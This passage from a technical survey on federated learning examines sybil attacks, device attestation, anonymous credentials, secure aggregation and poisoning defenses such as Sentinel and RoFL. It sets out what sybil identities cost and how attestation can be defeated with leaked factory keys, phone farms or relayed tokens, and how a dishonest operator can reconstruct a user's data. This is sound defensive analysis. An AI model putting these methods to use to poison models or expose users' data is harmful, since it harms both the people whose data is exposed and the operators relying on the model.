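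An issuer may also not know how to judge a foreign institution's license. Peltonen and Chomutare expect successful federations to be regional, because neighboring countries have similar laws and already trust one another. They add that even Europe still lacks a legal framework for health data networks that span several countries. A wider federation can at least connect its members, since the BloodCounts! platform runs in India and The Gambia as well as in Europe. But Zhang and colleagues measured the accuracy of federated training only in a simulation with data from 25 blood donation centers in England, so the benefit to more distant members is still unknown.

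Vetted enrollment may exclude those who would gain most from joining. In that simulation, which predicted iron deficiency from routine blood counts, federated training improved the model for 24 of the 25 centers, and the centers with the weakest models of their own improved the most. Tertulino and colleagues found a similar pattern among their simulated hospitals. In one division of the data, three hospitals where fewer than 1 percent of admissions ended in death gained 0.05 to 0.08 in AUC from joining, while two with death rates near 10 percent gained almost nothing. Part of this is unsurprising, because a weak model has more room to improve. But hospitals also have the most to learn from others about cases they rarely see, and for small hospitals that includes most kinds of cases.

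Excluding honest hospitals also makes the federation less secure. With twenty honest members, the median can tolerate at most nine insiders, but with ten, at most four. An attacker would also need only ten shells, rather than twenty, to make up half of the clients.

Peltonen and Chomutare suggest tiers of participation. Full partners have the complete range of legal, technical and clinical skills, while others contribute what they can and rely on full partners for the rest. A small clinic could then join with a university hospital's help, without needing its own lawyers and engineers. But if the hospital also runs the clinic's software and holds its key, a single break-in at the hospital would give an attacker both identities.

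## What does an attested device prove about a client?

An operator with millions of phone users cannot vet each of them as a medical federation vets hospitals. Remote attestation lets it check the phone instead of the person. This can keep out programs that imitate phones, so an attacker needs real ones. But attestation limits the number of sybils only if the operator also limits how many identities each phone can have, and it doesn't show whether a client's data is genuine.

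Bonawitz and colleagues chose attestation so that Google's phones could stay anonymous. They expected it to help admit only genuine devices and apps, and to give "some protection" against poisoning through compromised phones. They did not address content farms, where people use genuine, uncompromised phones to steer a model.

### From a hardware key to a signed statement

Attestation relies on a key that the phone's ordinary software cannot read. Many Android phones keep it in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor that the hardware isolates from the operating system. Others have a separate security chip. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Key and ID attestation*, both are highly resistant to remote attacks, but a TEE is only moderately resistant to hardware tampering.

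Android's basic scheme is called Key Attestation. With the checks recommended in Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation*, a federation could use it as follows:

1. The server sends the phone a challenge, a random value that it has never used before.
2. The app asks the phone's secure hardware to create a new key pair, and passes on the challenge.
3. The hardware uses its attestation key to sign a certificate for the new public key. The certificate also contains the challenge and a description of the phone, including whether it started with the manufacturer's own software, which security updates it has, and which app may use the new key.
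4. The app sends the server this certificate and a chain of others, each signed with the key in the next. The last one is a root certificate, which belongs to Google.
5. The server checks every signature, compares the root with those Google has published, and looks up every certificate in Google's list of revoked ones.
6. The server compares the challenge and the description with what it expects.
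7. The phone signs its updates with the new key, so the server can tell that they come from the same hardware.

The server has to check the certificates itself, because a compromised phone could falsely report that they were valid. An attacker can also extend a genuine chain with false certificates, so the server should trust only the description closest to the root. The challenge prevents an attacker from reusing an old certificate, much as the block hash in SyDeLP prevents a client from solving puzzles in advance.

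If all the checks succeed, Google vouches that the new key "is in hardware that Google believes to be secure" and has the properties listed in the certificate. The certificate describes the phone at the moment it created the key. If an attacker takes over the operating system later, the phone can still sign with that key. Attesting again in every round would help in some cases, but an attack that leaves the startup software unchanged might pass the new check too.

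### Genuine phone, genuine app

Many operators would leave part of this work to a service such as Google's Play Integrity. The app requests a token, and the operator's server uses it to obtain a verdict. According to Google's *Integrity verdicts*, the verdict covers whether the app matches a version that Google Play distributes and whether it is running on a certified Android device. Phones with signs of tampering and emulators that fail Google's checks don't get the label for a certified device. If the app includes a hash of its update in the request, an attacker cannot attach the verdict to a different update.

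Apple's equivalent is App Attest. The app creates a key in the Secure Enclave, the part of Apple's chips that stores secret keys, and asks Apple to certify the key. The operator's server checks the certificate once, then uses the key to verify signed messages from the app, called assertions. Apple's *Secure your apps with App Attest* (2026) recommends checking a counter in each assertion to detect repeats, and announces that the service extends to Macs with macOS 27. Apple's *Assessing fraud risk* states that a modified app on an unmodified device cannot create valid assertions, but that an attacker who modifies the operating system might get around this.

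Four claims about a client are easy to confuse: that it is a genuine device, that it runs a genuine app, that it is a different device from every other client, and that it trained honestly.

| | Genuine device | Genuine app | Distinct device | Honest training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key Attestation | Yes | Yes, if Android is intact | On newer phones, a rough 30-day count of certificates | No |
| Play Integrity | Yes | Yes | Optional hourly activity level and three stored bits | No |
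| App Attest | Yes | Yes, if the operating system is intact | Approximate 30-day count of keys | No |

The genuine-app check limits what an attacker can falsify. An intact app computes its update with the operator's own code, so the attacker can falsify the training data but cannot send an arbitrary update or declare a false number of examples. This rules out made-up updates such as MPAF's. It also makes each sybil weaker, since falsified data did less damage than falsified updates in simulations by Shejwalkar and colleagues.

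### One phone, many clients

A server that checks only for genuine phones can verify that every client had access to one, but not how many phones there are. If a phone costs $P$ and can supply $m$ identities, each sybil costs $P/m$, which approaches zero when nothing limits $m$.

An attacker can use the same phone more than once without hacking it. To protect users' privacy, Apple deletes App Attest keys when a user reinstalls the app, restores the phone from a backup or passes it on to someone else. The app then needs a new key, which makes it look like a new client to the server. A compromised phone can also act as a broker. An answer in *How can a compromised device pass attestations*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, describes a device set up only to produce attestations and pass them to illegitimate copies of the app elsewhere.

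Apple's remedy is a fraud metric, the approximate number of keys that a device has attested for an app in the past 30 days. The operator's server has to request the metric from Apple and apply its own limit. A limit of one would turn away some honest users who reinstall the app, while a limit of five would let an attacker have five sybils per phone.

Android's certificates can include a similar 30-day count for phones that get their keys over the internet. The Android Open Source Project suggests suspecting abuse when the count is some orders of magnitude above average, but that threshold would miss a phone with ten identities.

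Play Integrity can report how often an app has requested a token on the same device in the past hour. The lowest of the four levels covers up to ten standard requests. If registration takes one request and nothing else limits it, one phone can register 240 identities a day while staying at that level. At that rate, it would need 18 days to register the 4,286 sybils that make up 30 percent of a federation with 10,000 honest clients.

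Device recall comes closest to a firm limit. It lets a developer store three bits for each Android device on Google's servers without learning which device it is. According to Google's *Detect repeat abuse using device recall (beta)*, the bits survive a reinstall and a full reset of the phone, and Google keeps them for three years after the last use. An operator could set one bit when a phone registers and refuse any phone whose bit is already set. Apple's separate DeviceCheck service offers two such bits.

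This would also lock out an honest user who reinstalls the app or buys a used phone. But Google records the month when a developer last set each bit, so the operator could expire identities monthly and allow each phone one new registration per month. An honest user who reinstalls the app would then wait a few weeks at most, and an attacker would need one phone for each active sybil.

Android also has a Unique ID that would support a similar limit. The secure hardware computes it as

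$$\mathrm{HMAC}(T \,\Vert\, C \,\Vert\, R,\; K)$$

where HMAC is a hash function that uses a secret key, $T$ is the number of the current 30-day period, $C$ identifies the app, $R$ indicates whether the phone has undergone a reset since the ID last changed, and $K$ is a secret that never leaves the hardware. For a given app and period, only $R$ can vary, so a phone has at most two IDs. After 30 days it gets new ones, which the server cannot link to the old. Android reserves this feature for system software, so an ordinary app could not use it. Google's own federated learning service might.

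Phones don't register in the 2019 design, so the relevant measure is how often each phone takes part. Monthly bits are too coarse to track this, and the hourly count allows far more than the one session a night an honest phone might manage while charging.

### When attestation keys leak

Per-phone limits work only if the phones exist. Manufacturers put attestation keys into older Android phones at the factory, and some of these keys have leaked. Google finds leaked keys through its analysis of attestation data, social media and other public sites, and reports from security researchers. Someone who has a leaked key can sign certificates for any number of imaginary phones and describe each one in whatever way the server requires.

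When Google discovers a leak, it adds the affected certificates to its revocation list, usually within several days. A model may finish training in that time. A server that checks the list only at registration would keep any sybils it admitted before the revocation, so it should check again in every round.

Revocation affects honest users too, because their phones may rely on the same certificates. Google therefore considers how many phones a revocation would affect, and usually delays it if those phones can securely receive new keys. A leaked key from a popular model may stay valid longer than one from a rare model, which would make it more valuable to an attacker.

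With a newer method, Remote Key Provisioning, a phone creates its own attestation keys instead of receiving them at the factory. Google's servers issue short-lived certificates for these keys, separately for each app. Android 12 introduced this method, and phones that launch with Android 16 use only this method. According to Google, the leaks do not affect it. An attacker might still extract a key from one phone's hardware, but Google can revoke that phone without revoking others.

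Google also replaced its root certificate in 2026. Phones with remotely provisioned keys began to switch in February and were due to use only the new root by April 10. A server without the new root would then have rejected all of them. Older phones cannot replace their factory keys and continue to use the old root. An operator who wants to admit them has to keep trusting the old root, and therefore also accepts any leaked keys under it that Google has not yet found.

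### The price of an attested sybil

The simplest way to pass all these checks is to use real phones. A phone farm is a collection of real phones that a few people or programs operate together. Like emulated phones, they can be available for training all day.

The next table compares the cost of 4,286 sybils under different assumptions. Physical devices cost 25 dollars each, as before. Rented phones are assumed to cost 14 cents each per day, enough for a farm's owner to recover the purchase price in about six months, and training is assumed to last a week. The price of a leaked key is also an assumption.

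| How the attacker gets identities | Cost per sybil | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Buys phones, one identity each | 25 dollars | 107,150 dollars |
| Buys phones, five identities each | 5 dollars | 21,450 dollars |
| Rents phones for a week, one identity each | 0.98 dollars | 4,200 dollars |
| Registers one phone repeatedly for 18 days | 0.6 cents | 25 dollars |
| Buys a leaked factory key for 1,000 dollars | 23 cents | 1,000 dollars |

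Without a limit on clients per phone, attestation adds only 25 dollars to the cost of the attack, while American text-message verifications, which need no phone, cost roughly 1,100 dollars. With a firm limit, buying phones costs about a hundred times as much as the verifications, and renting them costs about four times as much.

Rental especially weakens a one-time check. If a phone attests only at registration and the app lets the attacker move the new key elsewhere, the farm needs the phone for only minutes. Secure hardware is supposed to keep the key on the phone, so the attacker would have to keep each phone available or compromise it. Requiring a signature from the hardware in every round keeps the farm's phones busy for as long as the attack lasts.

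A large federation's size protects it against attackers who buy or rent phones, because no phone farm has close to the 429 million sybils needed against a billion honest clients. But a leaked key costs the same whether the attacker wants a thousand sybils or a hundred million. An operator who uses Key Attestation directly could reduce this risk by limiting how many clients rely on the same factory certificate. With Play Integrity, the operator depends on Google to notice the leaked key. Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* describes automatic changes to a device's verdict when there is evidence of excessive activity or a compromised key.

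Play Integrity can also report whether another running app could control the device (Android Developers Blog, 2025). This may expose a farm that automates its phones, but it would not detect people typing by hand.

### Attesting the training

The checks described so far identify the app when it requests a certificate or token. An attacker who later exploits a flaw in the app may change what it does during training. Some researchers therefore extend attestation to the training process.

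Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats*, present a system called Sentinel. They have military federations in mind, where an enemy might break into the software of drones or sensors. Before deployment, the operator adds instructions to the training program that report its activity to a recorder in the TEE. The recorder tracks two things:

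- The control flow, meaning the order in which the program's functions call one another and return. A jump to unexpected code suggests that someone has hijacked the program.
- The critical variables. The learning rate, the batch size and the loaded dataset must stay unchanged during training. Model weights, gradients and losses may change, but only through the proper steps. A weight, for example, may change only when the optimizer updates it.

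After training, the TEE signs a hash of both records, the update, and the server's challenge for that round. The server compares the records with what a correct run would produce and discards the update if they don't match. It doesn't have to repeat the training, a requirement that was the main obstacle to using training as a proof of work.

Sentinel's tests used 100 clients and 30 rounds of training on pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10. The attackers either redirected the program to a malicious optimizer or replaced the honest update with a harmful one. The next table shows how often a backdoor worked when each client had pictures from only half the classes.

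| Rule | Clothing, redirected program | CIFAR-10, replaced update |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 18.4% | 67.8% |
| Krum | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| Median | 59.0% | 93.0% |
| FLTrust | 49.5% | 26.5% |
| Sentinel | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Sentinel reduced the backdoor's success to zero in every test, including those where all clients had similar data. This is strong evidence that it detects the two kinds of tampering it was built to detect. The results for attacks that only lower accuracy are less clear. Zhang and colleagues report that Sentinel gave the highest accuracy, but their figures show this in only five of eight settings. In two others, they list an accuracy of 84 percent or more for Krum on CIFAR-10, which looks like an error because every other method reached at most 69 percent.

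On a Raspberry Pi, a single-board computer, recording made training 9 to 20 percent slower and used less than 1 percent more memory. The server needed at most 6.3 milliseconds to check a report, so it could check 10,000 clients in about a minute. But reports grow with the amount of data. The largest was 119 kilobytes, for one pass over 256 pictures. At that rate, a client that makes five passes over 10,000 pictures would send a report of about 23 megabytes, which might be larger than the update.

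Sentinel checks that the dataset stays the same during training, but not where it came from. If an attacker flips the labels before the program loads them, the recorded run is still correct. The same gap exists in cross-silo federations that train on attested servers. *ExclaveFL* (Guo, Vaswani and colleagues, 2024) points out that ordinary attestation covers the software but not the data, so an institution can alter its dataset between rounds without the server detecting it.

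ExclaveFL therefore attests each task separately, along with hashes of its inputs and outputs, and records the results in a public log. An auditor can check that a hospital used the same dataset in every round and first ran an agreed program to remove outliers. This added at most 9 percent to the running time, even for language models such as GPT-2. Guo and colleagues also designed ExclaveFL not to rely on secrets in the computer's memory, because in an ordinary system, an attacker who obtains an attestation key can sign reports with any content. Current processors do not fully support this design, so the prototype ran on existing AMD hardware. A hospital that falsified its records before the first round could still pass the audit unless the outlier program caught the false records.

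### From the sensor to the model

Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, in *SLAPP*, close part of this gap by starting the proof at the sensor. Their system is for small devices such as smart meters, which have a simple form of TEE. It works in three stages:

1. The device proves that its dataset is empty.
2. Each time the server requests a reading, the device runs the approved sensor program and adds the result to the dataset. The TEE stores a hash of the new dataset.
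3. When the server requests training, the TEE compares the dataset with the stored hash. The device then trains, and the TEE signs the result.

In SLAPP, every signature also covers the program in the device's memory and the server's instructions. If an attacker changes the data between two stages, the hashes no longer match and the TEE does not produce a valid proof. The server has no access to the readings. It has each device's public key in advance, so SLAPP, unlike the phone services, can show that two clients are distinct devices, provided whoever registers the keys does so honestly.

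Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes tested SLAPP on a board with a 110-megahertz processor and 256 kilobytes of working memory. The board collected 120 hourly readings of electricity use and trained a very small network to predict the next hour's demand. SLAPP detected both altered data and an altered model. Training took 3.1 seconds, and the proof added about 0.7 seconds, mostly spent hashing the program memory. When training took 23 seconds, the proof added about 3 percent. A desktop computer checked and combined the results of 500 devices in less than a second.

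These are good results for a smart meter, but the method would be hard to transfer to a phone. The server has to know exactly which program is in the device's memory, and phone owners install and update many different apps. In its basic form, SLAPP also prevents other software from interrupting the training, so a phone would be unusable during training. Known techniques can relax the restriction on interruptions.

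SLAPP guarantees that the data came from the sensor, but not that the sensor measured anything typical or true. The owner of a smart meter can switch on heaters at odd hours, and the device will correctly record, train on and sign the resulting data. Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes exclude manipulation of the hardware and the physical environment from their guarantee. They suggest combining SLAPP with a robust aggregation rule to limit the damage, which works only while the manipulated devices are a minority.

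On a phone, the touchscreen is the sensor. If a content farm worker types a brand name a thousand times, the keystrokes, the phone and the app are all genuine, and the app trains on the keystrokes correctly. The indistinguishability argument is based on this kind of sincere training, so even a perfect version of SLAPP on every phone would not solve the problem that Bonawitz and colleagues set aside in 2019. Attestation does make the attack more laborious, because the farm needs a phone for each sybil and has to enter the data through the app.

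### Phones that fail the check

Most users can pass attestation without doing anything, but some cannot pass at all. Google's Play Integrity requires the Play Store and Play services, which excludes Android phones sold without Google's apps. Phones that launched with Android versions before 7.0 usually have no hardware attestation. They can produce similar certificates in software, but the signing key is in Android's public source code, so anyone can forge these certificates.

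Google made its verdicts stricter for phones with Android 13 or later in May 2025, and estimated how many fewer positive responses developers would get.

| Check | Estimated decrease |
|---|---|
| Genuine, certified device | 0.4% |
| User has installed or updated the app through Google Play | 2.5% |
| Optional signals, including hourly activity and device recall | 7% |
| Certified device with a security update in the past year | 14.5% |

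These figures are averages across apps and count only the losses from the change, so the total share of phones that fail is larger. They suggest that limiting identities per phone excludes more honest users than checking that the phone is genuine, because fewer phones provide the signals needed to limit identities.

The strictest check could also make an attack either more or less expensive. It may exclude the cheapest used phones, but if 14.5 percent of honest clients fail it too, the attacker needs 14.5 percent fewer sybils to reach the same share of clients. The attack becomes more expensive only if the cheapest phone that passes costs at least 29 dollars instead of 25. The excluded users are probably not a random sample either. People with old phones probably have lower incomes on average, and some may write in languages that are already rare in the data.

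Some phones fail even though they may be more secure than those that pass. A phone running GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android, can start with a locked, verified system, but it doesn't meet Play Integrity's standard for a certified device because the system isn't the manufacturer's. GrapheneOS's *Attestation compatibility guide* asks developers to use Key Attestation directly and accept its published startup keys. An operator could do this without weakening the check, though someone would have to add the new keys whenever GrapheneOS supports another phone.

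In practice, Google and Apple decide which phones can join a federation that requires attestation. Google's *High assurance digital credentials on Android* argues that open attestation interfaces keep users from depending on a single brand of device, and any manufacturer can build certified Android phones. But nearly all of these phones rely on Google's root keys. Manufacturers of phones without Google Play may create their own root, though Google knows of none that has. This adds no new dependence for Google's own keyboard, because Google is already the operator. For any other operator, a change in either company's rules could remove many clients at once.

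The services also limit how quickly a federation can grow. Play Integrity allows 10,000 requests per day by default, and only developers who publish on Google Play can ask for more. In *Questions About App Attestation Rate Limiting and AppID-Level Quotas*, another thread on Apple's forum, a developer cites Apple's advice to add no more than 10 million users per day when introducing App Attest, so an app with a billion users would need 100 days to add them all.

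An operator doesn't have to reject every phone that fails attestation. Google suggests that developers ask for additional verification from less trusted devices, and Apple advises them to assess the risk before blocking anyone. A federation could reserve perhaps a tenth of each round's weight for phones without attestation. However many sybils an attacker added to that group, their combined influence would stay below a tenth. But honest owners of old phones would share that tenth with the sybils, and during an attack they might have almost no influence on the model.

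## What does admission control do to participants' privacy?

To limit each person or phone to one identity, an operator has to recognize when the same one returns. This conflicts with the privacy that federated learning is meant to give users. Google adopted attestation to keep its phones anonymous, but if a phone signs every update with the same hardware key, the server has a complete record of when that phone took part.

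Enforcing a limit of one update per round requires little information about participants. The server only needs to check whether a client has already used its place in that round. It doesn't need the client's name or a way to recognize the client in the next round. Anonymous credentials, which cryptographers have studied since the 1980s, can provide this check. They don't stop an operator from admitting fake clients of its own to spy on a real one.

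### Counting clients without recognizing them

The best-known system of this kind is Privacy Pass, a protocol that websites use to limit how many requests each user can send. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) explains how it works. Applied to a training round, it would run as follows:

1. The client picks a random 32-byte string, the nullifier, and blinds it by combining it with a second random number.
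2. The issuer checks that the client is entitled to a token, signs the blinded value, and notes that this client has had its token for the round.
3. The client removes the blinding, which leaves a valid signature on the nullifier itself. The nullifier and the signature together are the token.
4. The client sends its update with the token. The server checks the signature and checks that it has not received this nullifier before.

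One version uses RSA signatures. The issuer publishes two numbers, $N$ and $e$, and keeps a third, $d$, secret. The client picks a random number $r$ and sends $m' = m r^e \bmod N$, where $m$ is a nullifier. The issuer returns $(m')^d$, which equals $m^d r$, and the client divides by $r$ to get the signature $m^d$.

With toy values $N = 33$, $e = 3$ and $d = 7$, a client whose nullifier is 5 and whose blinding number is 2 sends $5 \cdot 2^3 = 40$, which is 7 modulo 33. The issuer returns $7^7$, which is 28 modulo 33, and the client divides by 2 to get the signature, 14. Anyone can verify it by checking that $14^3$ is 5 modulo 33. The issuer sees only 7 and 28. A client with nullifier 8 and blinding number 14 would also have sent 7, so the issuer cannot tell which nullifier it signed. Real systems use 2,048-bit numbers and sign a hash of the nullifier.

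Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl each get one token for round 12. The issuer has a list of three names, and the server has a list of three nullifiers. Even an operator who holds both lists cannot match the names to the nullifiers. If Carl wants to send two updates, he has few ways to do it.

| What Carl tries | Why it fails |
|---|---|
| Sending a second update with the same token | The server already has his nullifier |
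| Asking for a second token | The issuer's list shows that he has had one |
| Making up a nullifier | He has no valid signature for it |
| Using a leftover token from round 11 | The issuer signs each round's tokens with a different key |

The mathematics hides Ana only among the clients who might have sent the same token. If she requests a token and the server receives one a second later, the timing reveals that it is hers, so clients should collect tokens in advance. A dishonest issuer could also sign Ana's tokens with a key it uses for nobody else. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, lists several such ways of partitioning users in its privacy considerations for Privacy Pass. Clients can protect themselves against single-user keys by checking that they all have the same public key.

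Each token takes about half a kilobyte of communication, or 500 kilobytes for 1,000 rounds. That is less than a single update to a model with 818,000 parameters, which takes about 3.3 megabytes at four bytes per parameter.

Losing clients' history is a more serious drawback. All methods that judge clients by their past, including FoolsGold and SyDeLP's scores, need to link a client's updates across rounds, which these tokens are designed to prevent. A server that catches a poisoned update can reject it, but it can't tell the issuer which client's token came with it, so the attacker can return in the next round with a clean record. Confiscating a deposit would also require identifying the client.

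### Rate-limited credentials

Two newer designs avoid a separate request to the issuer for every token. *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez, 2026) specifies ARC, in which a client gets one credential and can present it a fixed number of times in each "context". A training round could serve as the context, with a limit of one presentation.

Each presentation contains a tag, which the client computes from the credential's secret, the context and a counter. The client also proves that the counter is within the limit, without revealing its value. If Carl presents his credential twice in round 12, he has to reuse the counter, and the two tags match. In round 13 the new context gives him a different tag, which the server can't link to the old one. One visit to the issuer would therefore be enough for a whole training run.

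The other design, Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT), stores a balance in the credential. Whenever a client spends a credit, the server issues a new credential with the remaining balance, which it cannot link to the old one. An operator could perhaps use this to regain some of the control over clients that it loses through anonymity, by returning the credit only if the aggregation rule accepts the update. A client that the rule keeps rejecting would run out of credits without revealing who it is, but so would honest clients with unusual data. Cloudflare Research's *ACT Demo* also offers revocation, which sets a token's balance to zero.

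In both ARC and ACT, the server needs the issuer's private key to check a credential, so it could also issue credentials to clients that don't exist. Ordinary RSA tokens don't have this problem, because anyone can check them with the public key. Publicly verifiable versions of ARC and ACT are possible but less efficient.

ARC's future is also in doubt. According to the document history of *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (Faz Hernandez, Yun and Wood, 2026), the IETF's working group stopped work on it in July 2026 because it had found no attractive version that would keep presentations unlinkable once quantum computers can break today's cryptography. Patton (2026) points out in *Late binding with PQ privacy* that a quantum computer could forge the older tokens but could not link past tokens to the clients who requested them, because the blinding hides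 the nullifier perfectly. A federation can address future forgery with new keys and algorithms, but nobody can take back a record of who took part.

Cloudflare's and the IETF's work on these credentials is about website access, so using them for training rounds is an extrapolation. RoFL's proofs and Google's verifiable servers, discussed later in this section, were built for federated learning.

### One credential per person

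An anonymous token limits each holder to one place, but the issuer still has to know that two holders are different. If it relies on device attestation, an attacker with a hundred phones gets a hundred tokens. Proof of personhood would limit people instead of phones, so a content farm worker with fifty phones would count once.

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) argues for credentials that distinguish real people online while preserving their privacy. An issuer would give each person one credential, which they could use without revealing their name.

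Several projects try to verify that applicants are distinct people without using identity papers. World ID scans each applicant's iris and compares the result with earlier registrations. "Pseudonym parties" give one token to each person at a set of simultaneous events, since nobody can attend two of them. Idena has its participants solve puzzles within the same two-minute window. The last two are simultaneous tests of the kind that Douceur considered, with human presence or attention as the scarce resource. Puzzles work only while AI systems can't solve them, which no longer seems a safe assumption. The other methods exclude anyone who lives far from a scanner or a meeting, and few people would agree to an iris scan to help improve a keyboard app.

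A personhood credential also doesn't show that the person using it is the person it was issued to, so an attacker could buy credentials from other people. To control 30 percent of a federation with 10,000 clients, the attacker would need 3,000 credentials if they came from existing participants, because sybils would replace those participants' honest clients, or 4,286 if they came from people who would otherwise not join. If people sold for a dollar each, the attack would cost $3,000 to $4,286, compared with about $107,000 for buying phones. The one-dollar price is an assumption, but someone who doesn't care about the model gives up very little by selling.

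Anonymity makes this trade easier because the issuer of a blind signature doesn't know what it is signing. A seller can therefore submit the buyer's blinded nullifier as if it were their own, keeping the credential and selling only the tokens for one federation. Storing the credential's secret in a phone's secure hardware prevents copying but not relaying. Tokens that expire after one round would at least force the buyer to pay for every round, unless sellers install a program that forwards tokens automatically.

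A market in credentials still limits an attacker more than free registration does, because each person can sell only one credential. An attacker who wants to outvote a billion phone users needs the cooperation of about a billion people.

### What secure aggregation leaves the server to check

If admission control fails to keep Sybils out, the operator could try to detect them by inspecting clients' updates, but secure aggregation mostly prevents this. In the usual protocol, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. These numbers hide the individual updates but cancel when the updates are summed.

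| Client | Update | Masks | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | +20 and +7 | 31 |
| Ben | 5 | −20 and +11 | −4 |
| Carl | 9 | −7 and −11 | −9 |
| Sum | 18 | 0 | 18 |

The server gets the correct sum but cannot learn from the masked values what each client sent. It therefore cannot take the median of the clients' updates, measure distances between them as Krum does, or compare them for similarity as FoolsGold does. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) explains that clients could in principle do such calculations jointly under encryption, but that the overhead would be prohibitive.

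Noise added for privacy can hamper defenses that inspect the content of updates, even when the server receives each update individually. In *Mitigating Sybil Attacks on Differential Privacy based Federated Learning*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2020) had honest clients add random noise to their updates, while malicious clients added more than they should. The malicious clients all sent the same noisy update to get past the defense Krum, which is vulnerable to identical updates. The attack slowed training on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10. Their proposed defense excludes clients that report a high error with their updates, but sybils could presumably lie about that error.

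RoFL restores one check under secure aggregation, a limit on the size of each update. Each client sends a commitment to its update, which hides the values but prevents the client from changing them later. The client also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the update's norm is below a bound $B$ without revealing anything else. The server discards any update whose proof fails.

The bound $B$ has to shrink as training progresses because honest updates do. In one version, clients report the norms of their updates and the server sets $B$ to 1.5 times the median. The median tolerates a minority of false reports, so the server doesn't need to verify them.

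The proofs require a lot of computation and bandwidth. For 8,192 parameters, a client on a 16-processor cloud machine needed 5.5 seconds and sent about 1.6 megabytes, compared with 33 kilobytes for the bare parameters. At that rate, a model with 818,000 parameters would take each client about nine minutes and 157 megabytes per round. Lycklama and colleagues therefore added shortcuts. If the rule limits each parameter separately, the server can wait for the commitments and then check a random selection of parameters. If 1 percent of an update's parameters break the limit, a check of 1,000 parameters misses all of them only about once in 23,000 tries, but it would probably miss a single oversized parameter. Random checks also don't work for a limit on the length of the whole update, so in that case they compress the update instead.

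Norm bounds stop the most extreme attacks, in which a single client selected once plants a backdoor by scaling up its update. Without a bound, such a client could succeed by scaling its update 30-fold in a digit-recognition task, or 100-fold on CIFAR-10. With a suitable bound, the attack failed. In the digit task, where the server drew 30 clients per round, an attacker trying to make the model read 7s as 1s had almost no success when controlling up to two of them in every round, but succeeded more than half the time with eight.

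Rare inputs are much easier to attack. One malicious client in every round was enough to make the model misclassify 7s written in the European style. The attack worked half the time after 75 rounds, despite the norm bound. Lycklama and colleagues consider it unlikely that an attacker could have a client in every round of a large deployment, because this would require compromising hundreds of thousands of devices.

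That reasoning depends on what an identity costs. In a federation with 10,000 honest clients, an attacker would need 345 sybils to average one per round of 30 clients. They would cost about $8,600 at $25 per phone, or about $90 at the US price of a text-message verification. About a third of the rounds would contain no sybil and others would contain several, so the result might differ somewhat from the experiment. To average eight per round, the attacker would need about 3,640 sybils.

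RoFL limits the influence of each identity to $B$, so $s$ sybils can still contribute up to $sB$ together. The server can check only the size of their updates, so only admission limits $s$. RoFL assumes that this limit is already in place, since it requires a registry of the clients' public keys.

Deshmukh (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning: An Overview*, proposes two sybil attacks on RoFL but does not implement or test either. One uses sybils to attack rare inputs faster, which would very likely work given what Lycklama and colleagues found with a single client.

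In the second, sybils report large norms to raise the median and loosen the bound. This seems less useful. Suppose honest norms are spread evenly between 0.8 and 1.2, so that $B$ is 1.5. If 12 of 30 clients are sybils that report enormous norms, the median moves to about 1.14 and $B$ to 1.71, an increase of only 14 percent. With 16 sybils, the attacker can set $B$ at will, but it already controls a majority of the clients. Deshmukh concedes that the model would deteriorate noticeably before the attacker had enough sybils to manipulate the median.

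### When the operator creates the sybils

Secure aggregation exists because users may not want to trust the operator, but an operator that controls admission can defeat it. In the example with three clients, suppose the operator runs Ben and Carl as fakes. It knows they sent 5 and 9, so it subtracts 14 from the sum of 18 to get Ana's update, 4. If the fakes send zeros, the sum is her update.

None of the admission costs deters an operator that runs its own sybils, because it can waive their puzzles, return their deposits and sign their certificates. To isolate one participant in a round of 100, it needs only 99 sybils, even in a federation of millions. Anonymous tokens help a little by making it harder to target a particular person, but the operator can still isolate whoever joins the round.

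Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues tested this attack in *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy* (2023). They assume an operator who follows the rules in most rounds and attacks in a few, so the model still trains well and nobody becomes suspicious. A few colluding employees might be able to do the same. The attack is technically realistic, since Google researchers once added 189 artificial devices to Gboard's federation for a study and had them train alongside real users.

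The federation they attacked had a further protection, differential privacy. Random noise ensures that the published result would be almost equally likely with or without any one person's data. In the distributed version, the clients share the job of adding noise. With $M$ clients in a round, each adds noise to every parameter with a standard deviation of

$$\frac{\sigma c}{\sqrt{M-1}}$$

where $c$ is the maximum length of an update and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the protection. For $\sigma = 0.1$, $c = 1$ and 100 clients, each adds noise of about 0.01, and the sum contains noise of about 0.1. If 99 of the clients are the operator's and add nothing, only the victim's own 0.01 remains. The larger the round, the less noise the victim adds and the worse the exposure.

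An update is not yet a photograph or a message. To get from one to the other, the operator also changes the model that it sends out. It sets the first layer's weights so that each neuron reacts to only a few training examples, and the resulting update then contains near-copies of single examples. (Boenisch and colleagues took this method, "trap weights", from earlier work.)

In one experiment, 50 clients each trained on 20 small pictures in a round. The next table shows how many of the victim's pictures the operator could separate from the rest.

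| Operator's sybils | Honest clients, including the victim | Pictures separated |
|---|---|---|
| 49 | 1 | 86.7% |
| 45 | 5 | 63.3% |
| 40 | 10 | 40.0% |
| 30 | 20 | 25.0% |
| 20 | 30 | 13.3% |
| 10 | 40 | 0% |

Even with an honest majority of 30 clients out of 50, the operator could separate more than a tenth of the victim's pictures. The copies were noisy, but the same picture often appeared in the updates of many neurons. By grouping and averaging similar copies, Boenisch and colleagues recovered recognizable pictures in a test with noise for rounds of 100 clients. They also recovered text from movie reviews, though less reliably when the model already classified a review correctly.

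### Why the obvious replies fall short

Each client could add the full amount of noise instead of a share. This is local differential privacy, and it protects Ana even if everyone else is fake. But when all 100 clients are honest, the sum contains noise of 1.0 instead of 0.1, which makes the model considerably worse.

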